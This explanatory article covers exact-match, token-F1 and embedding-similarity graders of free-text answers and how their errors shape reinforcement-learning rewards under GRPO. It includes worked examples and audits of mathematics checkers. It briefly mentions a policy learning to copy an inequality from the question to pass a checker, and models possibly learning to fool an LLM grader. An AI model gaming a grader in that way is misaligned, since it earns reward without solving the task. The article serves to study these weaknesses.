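# Exact match and embedding similarity as graders of free-text answers and as rewards in reinforcement learning

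## What is a grader, and how does a grade train a model?

Language models answer most questions in free text, and a single test can produce thousands of answers, too many for people to mark by hand. A grader is a program that scores each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, the correct answer stored with the question. The simplest grader, exact match, gives 1 if the two are the same string after ignoring trivial differences such as capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. Embedding similarity compares their meanings. A neural network turns each text into a vector of numbers, and the score depends on how closely the two vectors point in the same direction.

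The score can be used to measure the model or as a reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers in that field usually call the grader a verifier and the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, states that RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models.

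### From "correct" to "equivalent to the reference"

SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, includes a question about how much researchers expect sea levels to rise from 1990 to 2100. The reference answer is "50–140 cm". The answers "0.5–1.4 m" and "between half a metre and 1.4 metres" give the same range, and nobody can list every such wording in advance.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines grading as deciding whether a response R belongs to the set of correct answers to a question Q. If the set has one member, comparing strings is enough. If it has many, the grader instead checks whether R is equivalent to a single reference answer, given Q. Reinforcement learning routinely uses this substitute. In *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, the reward for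 a mathematics answer is 1 if a function called "is_equivalent" returns true for the answer and the reference, and −1 otherwise. To make equivalence nearly trivial to check, a language model rewrote questions so that every reference was an integer. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the rewritten question asked for a + b + c.

Equivalence to a reference is usually easier to check than correctness, but a correct answer may not be equivalent to the reference. If a question asks for any prime number above 100 and the reference is 101, then 103 is correct but not equivalent. Equivalence can also be harder to check. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for a graph containing a cycle, where finding a cycle is simple but deciding whether the graph matches a stored one under some relabelling can be much harder. They also exclude translation, summarisation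 and coding, and for their own tests they kept only questions with a single correct answer, which removed more than half of the data. Improving the comparison cannot fix grading errors caused by a wrong reference. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query tasks.

The standard definition of equivalence comes from Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*. An answer is good in place of the reference if it meets two conditions, both judged in the light of the question and the passage:

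1. It contains at least the relevant information that the reference contains.
2. It adds nothing misleading and no excessive superfluous information.

The answer has to serve the person asking at least as well as the reference would, so swapping the two can change the grade. Suppose the question is why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species, and the reference is "the location". A model's answer passes if it adds that the city lies in the border region of several big floral regions. If that longer answer were the reference, "the location" would fail because it omits something relevant. Similarly, "rain" fails against the reference "infrequent rain" when the question is about the weather of Southern California.

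Whether two answers are equivalent also depends on the question. "Secondary school" is equivalent to "secondary school teachers" if the question asks which types of teachers are retiring, but not if it asks about schools. Occasionally the passage matters too. "Queen Bees" can stand for "women" in a question about who Tesla thought would run the world, but only because the passage uses the phrase as a metaphor. Bulian and colleagues estimate that 2 to 3% of examples need such a close look at the passage.

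Human raters saw the question, the passage and both answers. They first said whether the second answer was completely different from the first. If it wasn't, they said whether it would tell the asker at least as much, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. Two raters picked at random agreed on the same example 92% of the time. This agreement is high enough to judge graders against human ratings, but a grader that differs from one rater in a few cases out of a hundred may agree with another rater in those cases.

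String equality and the cosine of the angle between two vectors are symmetric, and in their plain form they ignore the question, so neither can fully capture a relation that is asymmetric and depends on the question. Other graders take the question as an input. Bulian and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT, on their human ratings to predict whether a pair of answers is equivalent. A more recent method is to give a large language model the question, the reference and the answer, and ask whether the answer matches the reference. When Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek v3 grade answers to competition mathematics, including the reference raised its agreement with the correct grades from 0.72 to 0.98, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did not study whether a model under training could learn to fool such a grader.

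### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of all wrong answers that are accepted, and the false-negative rate is the share of all correct answers that are rejected. For a similarity score, these rates can be calculated only after someone sets a threshold above which an answer counts as correct. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but produces more false negatives.

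Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are correct, and the grader has a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10%. It rejects 8 of the 40 correct answers and accepts 6 of the 60 wrong ones. The reported accuracy is 38%, close to the true 40%, although the grader has misjudged 14 answers. (One minus the sum of the two rates, here 0.7, is Youden's J, a common summary of a grader's quality.)

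What counts as a grading error depends on what the designer wants to reward. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the aim is valid reasoning, a correct final answer that rests on flawed steps is a false positive. Studies that compare short answers with a reference mostly ignore the reasoning and judge a grade by whether the final answer is correct.

### A measurement and a reward

A grade used only for measurement does not change the model. Averaging the grades over a test gives an accuracy figure, which the grader's errors distort. The distortion may be harmless, as in the example of the 100 answers, or it may lower every model's accuracy by the same amount and leave their ranking intact, but one cannot count on this. Chandak and colleagues found that the ranking of several models changed when they replaced multiple-choice scoring with matching of free-text answers.

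When a grade is used as a reward, it changes the model that produces the next answers. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks two quantities during training: the average reward from the imperfect grader, which the training procedure maximises, and the true reward, which is the average a perfect grader would give to the same answers. Only the true reward shows whether the model has improved. The grader's error rates can also change during training, because the model may produce more or fewer of the answers on which the grader fails. A false-positive rate measured on a fixed set of answers before training may therefore no longer be accurate halfway through.

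In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) used one model to reward answers during training and another to measure the results. They trained a small language model on questions that require several facts at once. The reward for each sampled answer was the probability that a second model, SanSi, assigned to it without seeing the reference answer. SanSi can make up to eight passes, running its layers over their own output, before it returns a probability. A third model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared the final answers with the references, and its grades were not used for training. Before training, 37.0% of the answers were correct. Training on the eight-pass reward raised the share to 52.1%, while training on the one-pass reward left it at 37.5%. The researchers think this is probably because the one-pass reward more often ranked a wrong answer above a right one.

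The one-pass run did make the model's answers twice as long, though. The extra words lowered token F1, a score based on the words that answer and reference share, from 39.5 before training to 29.1, although just as many answers were correct. Anyone relying on token F1 would have wrongly concluded that the model had got worse at the questions.

### One step of GRPO

Models are usually trained on grades with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced the method, and *ReAPO* (2026) still describes it as the most popular approach to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It chooses each token according to a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities.

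1. The policy answers the same question G times. In *DeepSeekMath* G was 64, and in *DAPO* it was 16.
2. The grader gives each answer a reward r.
3. The training program computes the advantage of each answer: it subtracts the average reward of the group and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. The program changes the policy's parameters so that the tokens of answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. Further terms in the formula keep the policy from moving too far at once.

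In symbols, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G).

Take a group of four with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. With *DAPO*'s rewards of 1 and −1 the result would be the same, since the normalisation removes the scale. (Programs that use the sample standard deviation, with G − 1 in the denominator, get ±0.87.)

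Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so the training step doesn't distinguish the words that determined the grade from the rest. When an answer is accepted, its units, phrasing and layout become more likely along with its content.

For rewards of 0 and 1 the formula simplifies. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that if p is the share of accepted answers, an accepted answer has the advantage √((1 − p)/p) and a rejected one −√(p/(1 − p)). A rare success therefore gets a strong push upwards, and a rare failure a strong push downwards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, add a result about the update as a whole. Its direction is the difference between what would favour the accepted answers and what would favour the rejected ones, and the factor that scales this difference is the standard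 deviation of the rewards. For a group of four the values are:

| Accepted answers | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected | Scale of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 0 |

When all four rewards are equal, each equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs commonly add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) Such groups are common. If the policy's answers pass with probability p, all G rewards in a group are equal with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a question on which 95% of answers pass, that is about two-thirds of groups of eight. From recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would yield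 no update. *DAPO* discards these groups and samples more questions until the batch is full. Adding this filter as the last of several changes raised the system's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50.

Because the step compares answers within a group, one wrong grade affects the whole group. Suppose two of the four answers are correct and the grader wrongly rejects one of them. The rewards become 1, 0, 0, 0. The rejected answer's advantage drops from +1 to −0.58, the same as the wrong answers', while the other correct answer's advantage rises to +1.73. If the grader instead accepts one of the wrong answers, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, and that wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.58, the same as each correct one. If only one answer in the group is correct and the grader rejects it, every reward is 0 and the question produces no update.

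Mroueh also proves, under idealised conditions, that GRPO raises the probability of success above the starting model's. "Success" in the proof means a reward of 1, for any reason, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. Suppose the policy answers the sea-level question correctly four times, twice with "50–140 cm" and twice with "0.5–1.4 m". A perfect grader would accept all four answers and leave the policy unchanged. Exact match returns 1, 1, 0, 0, which makes the policy less likely to answer in metres. This even split also gives the largest update scale possible for a group of four.

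## How does exact match work, and where does it fail?

The sea-level answers are short strings that a program can compare directly, but most answers aren't. A model may write a page of reasoning first, so the program has to find the final answer in the text and convert it to a standard form before comparing it with the references. An error at any of these steps can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

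### Extracting the answer

Researchers usually tell the model how to mark its final answer and then search for the mark. In mathematics the mark is often \boxed{}, a LaTeX typesetting command that draws a frame around a formula. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) takes the last box, because a model may revise its answer, and counts braces to find where the box ends. When a prose answer follows a chain of reasoning, *BOS Summary* (2026) takes the text after "Answer:".

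Models sometimes omit the answer marker, so many programs have fallback rules. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) lists four patterns to try in turn: a number after four hash signs, a box, the words "the answer is", and the last standalone number. The extraction found a number in more than 99.9% of outputs, but it may not be the right one. For example, the last rule would extract 3 from "she has 12 apples left after 3 days". On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, most failures came from missing boxes rather than formulas the parser couldn't read.

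Graders normally count an output as wrong when they can't extract an answer from it, so measured accuracy depends partly on how well a model follows formatting instructions. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers from outputs without a usable answer and from crashes and timeouts, but counts all three as incorrect in its accuracy figures.

The effect can be large. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. To get credit for a mathematics answer, a model had to introduce it with "Final answer is" and follow it with "I hope it is correct." The grader found nothing in "Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars". Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company re-graded all 3,751 submitted models with a more tolerant checker. The average model gained 61 of the 1,324 problems,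 or 4.66 points. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because these models usually box their answers and the old program couldn't read the boxes. The top 20 changed thoroughly, so this was not an error that lowers every score by the same amount. (In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), extraction failures on a single multiple-choice test range from 0% to 97.6% of answers, depending on the model.)

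### Normalising and comparing

The standard rules for short answers go back to *SQuAD* (2016), which ignored punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". *BOS Summary* still uses them ten years later. Its program converts both strings to lower case, removes punctuation and articles, and collapses repeated spaces, so that "The Eiffel Tower." and "eiffel tower" become the same string. The grader then goes through the list of references and keeps the best result. For an answer c and a set of references A:

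EM(c, A) = 1 if norm(c) = norm(a) for at least one a in A, and 0 otherwise.

Removing punctuation can mean deleting each mark or replacing it with a space, and both can cause errors. Deletion turns "s-block" into "sblock", which doesn't match "s block", and it makes "1.5" and "15" identical. Using a space instead matches "s-block" to "s block" but turns "56,000" into "56 000", which doesn't match "56000".

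The order of the steps matters too. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a post about the reading test DROP, describes a case in which a model correctly answered "10", then produced two line breaks and the word "Passage:". The program split the text at spaces and hyphens but not at line breaks, so it treated all of this as one unit. It then rewrote numbers as decimals, which turned the reference answer into 10.0 but left the model's output unchanged because the unit wasn't a number. A later step separated the 10 from the rest, but 10 didn't match 10.0. A second fault cut every answer off at the first full stop, so 12.25 became 12. None of the five models that the investigators examined got any decimal answer right, and Hugging Face took DROP off the leaderboard.

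People also fail exact match. SQuAD collected at least three human answers to each test question and graded the second against the others. It matched only 77.0% of the time, and most mismatches came from inessential words, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". In *Quasar* (2017), another question set, human testers lost points for entering "0" where the reference was "zero".

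### Looser comparisons

One remedy is to accept other names for the same thing. In Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the only reference answer for "Who is the Chief Executive Officer of Apple?" was "Timothy Donald Cook", so "Tim Cook" was marked wrong. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, added aliases from Wikipedia and from Freebase, a database of facts. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this raised the average number of accepted answers per question from 1 to 14, and the same model's exact-match score from 49.9% to 54.7%. The gains on Natural Questions and SQuAD were only 1.5 and 0.7 points. TriviaQA gained most because 93% of its answers are named entities, the kind of answer that has aliases in a database.

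Of 50 newly accepted answers checked in each dataset, 47 to 50 were correct. But when Si and colleagues used the aliases to find passages for training a model, 16 of 50 SQuAD examples were wrong. One question asked for a city in France, but the alias of "Paris" was "France". Another question had the answer 3, and its alias "III" matched part of "APG III", the name of a plant classification.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision P is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. The score is their harmonic mean,

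F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and with several references the grader keeps the highest value. Take the answer "rain" and the reference "infrequent rain". The answer's only word is in the reference, so P = 1. The answer has one of the reference's two words, so R = 0.5. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67, although the answer is wrong because it leaves out "infrequent". If "rain" were the reference and "infrequent rain" the answer, P and R would swap and the score would stay the same.

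The scores that Bulian and colleagues give for their example pairs show why no threshold separates right answers from wrong ones:

| Reference | Model's answer | Token F1 | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.84 | no |
| secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.80 | yes |
| infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | no |
| location | the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions | 0.14 | yes |
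| 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 | yes |

P, NP and co-NP are classes of computational problems, and the two statements about them are different conjectures. A threshold of 0.7 grades "rain" and "secondary school" correctly but accepts the wrong conjecture and rejects the last two answers. The best threshold also has to be found for each dataset. *CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) compared token F1 with hand grading on 1,688 answers about cause and effect. Token F1 misjudged 51 answers at a threshold of 0.5, 303 at 0.3 and 100 at 0.7.

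For mathematics, programs compare values instead of words. A numeric tolerance accepts answers close enough to the reference, such as 0.333333 for 1/3. Programs can also compare answers symbolically. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, the checker behind the re-graded leaderboard, converts both answers into algebraic expressions. If the strings and the structures differ, it compares the numbers to a set precision, or subtracts one expression from the other and checks whether the result simplifies to zero. It can also check whether two sets or matrices are equal.

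Each rule of this kind determines what counts as an answer. If the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2 and the model gives the interval (1, 2), Math-Verify accepts it. If the reference is the interval, Math-Verify deliberately rejects the inequality, because a model told to solve an inequality could otherwise learn to copy it from the question. The library also repairs malformed formulas, so an answer may pass in an evaluation but fail in reinforcement learning, where Hugging Face recommends turning most of these repairs off so that the model learns to write valid LaTeX.

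### Why correct answers fail

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, collected the answers of 12 systems to 301 questions from Natural Questions. Two annotators judged the answers with the help of a search engine, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected, and the researchers sorted these by cause. Of the 493, 50.3% meant the same as the reference in different words. Another 20.6% answered questions that require a list or have many possible answers, and 15.0% were more or less specific than the reference. The remaining 14% or so involved ambiguous questions or wrong references.

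The simplest failures come from differences in surface form. When a question asks whose army liberated Warsaw, exact match marks "Napoleon" wrong if the reference is "Napoleon's". Li and colleagues found the same problem with "Mt. Everest" and "Mount Everest". Better normalisation can fix many such cases one by one, but it can't do much when the answer is "He never graduated from the university" and the reference is "no", because the two strings share no words.

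Comparing quantities in different units requires arithmetic, which exact match doesn't do. "50–140 cm" and "0.5–1.4 m" are the same range but share no token. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang et al., 2026) lists similar pairs with a token F1 of 0, including "1472 km" and "1,472 kilometres", and "2" and "Second" as the number of a stanza. Math-Verify removes units, turning 10 cm into 10. This helps when only one answer has a unit, but it doesn't convert between units. 50 cm and 0.5 m would therefore become different numbers, 50 and 0.5, while 10 cm and 10 m would both become 10.

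Added detail is a problem because models tend to answer in full sentences. Exact match rejects "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" if the reference is "1995", and such cases made up 10.1% of the 493. Token F1 reduces the penalty but still lowers the score with every extra word, even if the extra words improve the answer. For example, Bulian and colleagues' raters approved of "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" as an acquired cause of immunodeficiency when the reference was only "HIV/AIDS".

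In other cases, such as "secondary school", the verdict depends on the question. Li and colleagues add the example of "more blue ice", which is equivalent to "more" only if the question is whether there will be more or less blue ice. Normalisation rules can't handle such pairs because they use only the strings, not the question. The required specificity also depends on the question. Both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" answer the question of when the United States added the 50th star to its flag, but only the second would answer a question about the exact day.

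### Why the list of references is never complete

Exact match and token F1 both compare an answer with each reference and keep the highest score, so adding a reference can raise a score but never lower it. With one reference per question, three systems had token F1 scores of 73.3, 86.6 and 87.3 on SQuAD. With all available references, three per question on average, Bulian and colleagues got 80.8, 94.2 and 95.0. Most of the second and third systems' apparent errors were therefore due to having only one reference.

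Adding more reference answers helps less and less, however, because annotators tend to write the common wordings first and leave a long tail of rare ones. Databases of aliases help with names but do little for quantities or ordinary phrases, and a sentence such as "He never graduated from the university" has too many paraphrases to list. Some of the missing answers are different facts, not different wordings. For example, Beijing was previously known as both Peking and Jicheng, but the list for that question didn't include Jicheng. Any government monopoly is a correct answer to a question that asks for an example of one, and the correct answer to "when does the next episode of iZombie air?" depends on the day the question is asked.

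A reference can also be a regular expression, a pattern that covers several wordings at once. Kamalloo and colleagues tested an older dataset with such references and found that matching against them still underestimated accuracy, by 9.9 points on average. A list of references can also be too long, since, as Si and colleagues remark, a list of all possible strings would give every model a perfect score.

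### An audit of four mathematics checkers

A mathematical checker should work better, since one expression can stand for all its equivalent forms. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tests whether four common checkers do, using a method that needs no human judges. Xin rewrites a reference answer in a way that is guaranteed to preserve its meaning, such as adding a full stop or changing 1/3 to an unreduced fraction. If a checker rejects the rewritten answer, the rejection is certain to be a false negative. Rewrites that change the meaning, such as adding 1, test for false positives in the same way.

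Xin applied 43 such transformations, in 14 groups, to 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,000 were synthetic because sets and intervals are rare in real datasets. This gave 307,420 verdicts. Two of the checkers were settings of Math-Verify, one that looks for LaTeX and one that looks only for plain expressions such as 1/2. The third was the string normaliser used with DeepSeekMath. The fourth, a cascade, first compares strings, then numbers with a tolerance, then symbolic expressions. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of input that it claims to handle:

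| Checker | Correct rewrites accepted | Inputs with a verdict | Accepted, among verdicts | Accepted, all 31,266 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% | 87% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% | 42% |

The last column is calculated from Xin's counts and includes inputs outside a checker's stated scope. With these included, the string normaliser loses its lead because it rejects every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction. A caveat to the 53.8% score is that Hugging Face advises users to combine both kinds of extraction for model outputs unless they control the format. Without the synthetic references, the range is narrower, from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade scores slightly higher than the normaliser.

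In Xin's test, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX setting and 74.1% of those of the plain setting. Hugging Face had earlier attributed failures to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. The LaTeX setting accepted all 2,062 unreduced fractions. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses such a case, 12/36 against 1/3, to illustrate a false negative. But the LaTeX setting rejected \frac{1}{2} when a full stop or a line break followed. How often this happens in practice depends on how the answer is extracted. A full stop usually falls outside a box, but a program that takes everything after "Answer:" includes it.

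The cascade never rejected a correct rewrite, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of inputs because the parser broke down. Unreduced fractions caused about half of these breakdowns. If a training program records a breakdown as a reward of 0, the policy gets the same signal as for a wrong answer. The program could instead detect the breakdown and call a second checker or leave the answer out of the group. False rejections are harder to repair because they look like any other rejection. Breakdowns can also make a checker look more accurate than it is. A checker that crashed on every wrong answer of some kind would seem to have a false-positive rate of zero on that kind, so Xin reports no rate for such cases.

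The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs, so naming the library is not enough to make a published accuracy reproducible. The audit can't be used to estimate how far off any model's score is, because real models don't produce the 43 kinds of rewrite in equal proportions. Xin also didn't train any model on the verdicts.

### Wrong answers that pass

Strict string equality almost never accepts a wrong answer, because an answer identical to the reference is wrong only if the reference is wrong. Natural Questions has some wrong references, such as "K'iche" for the largest ethnic group in Mexico, where the correct answer is "Mestizos". Most false positives come from rules that make the comparison more tolerant.

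Xin found a clear example in the cascade. Its numeric step accepts an answer if

|answer − reference| ≤ 0.0001 × |reference|.

The cascade permits an error of 0.01% of the reference. For a reference of 500 that is 0.05, so 501 fails. For 10,000 it is 1, so 10,001 passes, and for a million the cascade would accept anything within 100. In a test of 1,287 answers that were off by one, it accepted all 206 where the reference was 10,000 or more and none where it was smaller, so its average false-positive rate of 16% describes neither group. The other three checkers rejected every answer. A relative tolerance makes sense for measurements and rounded decimals, but not for counts, because a count that is off by one is wrong however large it is.

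Word overlap also produces false positives, because the word that decides whether an answer is correct counts no more than the others. Wan and colleagues found a token F1 of 0.67 for "June 16, 1909" as a director's birthday, where the reference was "June 16, 1911", because two of the three tokens agree. "Laurel McGraw Wagner" got the same score against "Lauren McGraw Wagner". The answer ℤ₂, the integers modulo 2, scored 1.00 against the reference 2ℤ, the even integers, which is a different object written with the same symbols. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) describes the same weakness in ROUGE, another score based on shared words, which can rate "23 episodes" highly against "24 episodes". ROUGE also finds no match between "elevation" and "relief", though both are good answers to a question about topographic maps. As a reward, token F1 would give 0.67 for the wrong birthday and 0 for the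 correct river length in kilometres.

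## How does embedding similarity work, and where does it fail?

ROUGE can't match "elevation" with "relief" because it compares words as strings. Embedding similarity can in principle, because the neural network gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts in its training text.

### From a text to a vector

An embedding model first splits the text into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each. The layers of the network then adjust each token's vector based on the other tokens, so "relief" gets one vector in a sentence about maps and another in a sentence about pain. But a grader usually embeds the answer without the question, so the one-word answer "relief" has no such context.

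The program then has to combine the token vectors into one vector for the whole text. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, describe the two standard ways. Mean pooling takes the average,

v = (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_T) / T,

where T is the number of tokens and h_t is the vector of token t. Last-token pooling keeps only h_T, which in most language models is the only vector that can reflect the entire text, because each token has access only to those before it. The result is a list of 384 numbers in a small model such as all-MiniLM and 4,096 in Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large one.

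A language model that has only learned to predict the next token is a poor judge of whether two sentences mean the same, so developers train it further on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or a sentence and its paraphrase. This is called contrastive training. For a text a and its partner p, a common form of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L = −log( exp(cos(a, p)/τ) / Σ_x exp(cos(a, x)/τ) ),

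where cos is the cosine similarity, x runs over p and the other texts in the same training batch, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The loss falls when the vectors of a and p move closer together and those of a and the other texts move apart.

Most of the other texts in a batch are about something else, so the model can greatly lower the loss by detecting only what a text is about. It has to separate "guilty" from "not guilty" only if both occur in the same batch. Developers add some difficult pairs like this, but they can't cover every small change that makes an answer wrong. Rizwan and colleagues think that models trained this way tend to rely on the easiest signal available, often an obvious difference in names or other salient details.

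### Cosine similarity and BERTScore

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and each has length 5, so their similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96.

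BERTScore, which dates from 2019, doesn't pool the token vectors. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022), in *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, describe how it matches the tokens of the answer and the reference and builds a score from the highest cosine similarities. If the answer has tokens a_1, …, a_m and the reference has tokens r_1, …, r_n, then

P = (1/m) Σ_i max_j cos(a_i, r_j),

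R = (1/n) Σ_j max_i cos(a_i, r_j).

BERTScore combines precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, as token F1 does. It scores each word by its similarity to the closest word in the other text, whereas token F1 only counts the word as present or absent.

Suppose the reference is "not guilty" and the answer is "guilty". Assume, for illustration, that the answer's "guilty" has a similarity of 0.95 with the reference's "guilty" and 0.55 with "not". The first figure is below 1 because the two words have different contexts. The answer's only token has a best match of 0.95, so P = 0.95. The reference's two tokens, "guilty" and "not", have best matches of 0.95 and 0.55, so R = (0.95 + 0.55)/2 = 0.75. F1 is 2 × 0.95 × 0.75 / 1.70, or 0.84.

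The opposite verdict therefore scores 0.84, compared with 0.67 under token F1. The score is higher because "not" gets 0.55 for its slight similarity to "guilty". The correct answer "acquitted" scores lower than this wrong answer. With similarities, again invented, of 0.70 to "guilty" and 0.40 to "not", it has P = 0.70, R = 0.55 and F1 = 0.62.

BERTScore has an option to give common words less weight, so that matches on "the" or "of" don't dominate the score. "Not" is also a common word, so with this option, omitting it would lower the score even less.

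Users also have to choose which layer to take the token vectors from. Rizwan and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could recover the original word very accurately from the vectors of the earliest layers, so a BERTScore that uses those layers is likely to behave much like word overlap. Later layers separated paraphrases from misleading lookalikes more reliably, but shared words still caused errors at every layer.

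### Why a threshold is hard to choose

A training program can use a similarity score directly as a reward, but calculating accuracy or assigning a reward of 0 or 1 requires a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 is popular, but how strict it is depends on the embedding model.

Real embedding models crowd their vectors into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts get high similarity scores. If the vectors pointed in random directions, two unrelated texts would have a similarity close to 0, with typical deviations of around 1/√d for vectors of d numbers, or 0.04 for d = 768. The temperature in the training loss contributes to the crowding. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) notes that the model E5 was trained with a temperature of 0.01. A text with a similarity of 0.85 then has e⁵, or about 148, times the weight in the loss of a text with 0.80. Tiny gaps near the top of the scale are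 therefore enough to keep the loss low, so training does little to spread the scores out.

Tacheny compared six widely used models on 1,379 sentence pairs whose similarity people had rated on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The raters gave 24.5% of the pairs at least 0.8. In the table, precision is the share of accepted pairs that belong to this group:

| Model | Pairs with cosine ≥ 0.8 | Precision at 0.8 | Precision at 0.8 after calibration |
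|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

Text pairs given a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 when one embedding model computed the cosine and 0.189 when another did. The six models ranked the pairs almost equally well, so most of the disagreement comes from differences in scale. Tacheny removed these differences through calibration, using 5,749 other rated pairs to fit an increasing function for each model that converts its cosines into human ratings.

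Calibrating scores with an increasing function doesn't change their order, so a wrong answer that scored higher than a right one still does. The calibrated score also estimates how similar people would find two sentences, not the probability that an answer is correct. Even as estimates of similarity ratings, the calibrated scores were too low on two other datasets with different rating instructions.

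The best threshold also depends on the question. If a question asks for a year, wrong years look much like the right one, so the threshold would have to be close to 1. That threshold would reject most correct answers to a question that asks for a reason, because people can word a reason in many ways. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured a related effect on short instructions and hypotheses. The best thresholds for similarly worded and differently worded pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26. Subject matter also affects the threshold. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.80 to spot unsupported answers about US federal regulations, but needed 0.58 to spot new material in literary texts.

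A grader could vary its threshold with word overlap, which is easy to compute. Frias fitted a classifier to the cosine and overlap of one set of test pairs, then tried it on two other sets of texts. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct pairs it accepted and the share of wrong pairs it rejected, was 0.750 on the first and 0.533 on the second, which came from a separate writing session. Guessing gives 0.5. The relation between wording and meaning had shifted from one set of texts to the other.

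Ready-made graders come with a fixed threshold. LlamaIndex, a software library for building applications on language models, includes a grader that accepts any answer whose similarity to the reference answer is at least 0.8. On Frias's test pairs, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. Youden's J ranged from 0.025 to 0.175, so the grader was close to uninformative. Frias wrote many of the wrong answers to resemble the right ones, so these rates don't apply to ordinary answers.

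### Related answers and equivalent answers

Wrong answers from a competent model usually have the right topic and type. A model that gets the capital of a country wrong will still name a city, probably in the same country. Contrastive training gives related texts similar embeddings, and the wrong city is closely related to the right one, so high similarity is weak evidence that two answers to the same question are equivalent.

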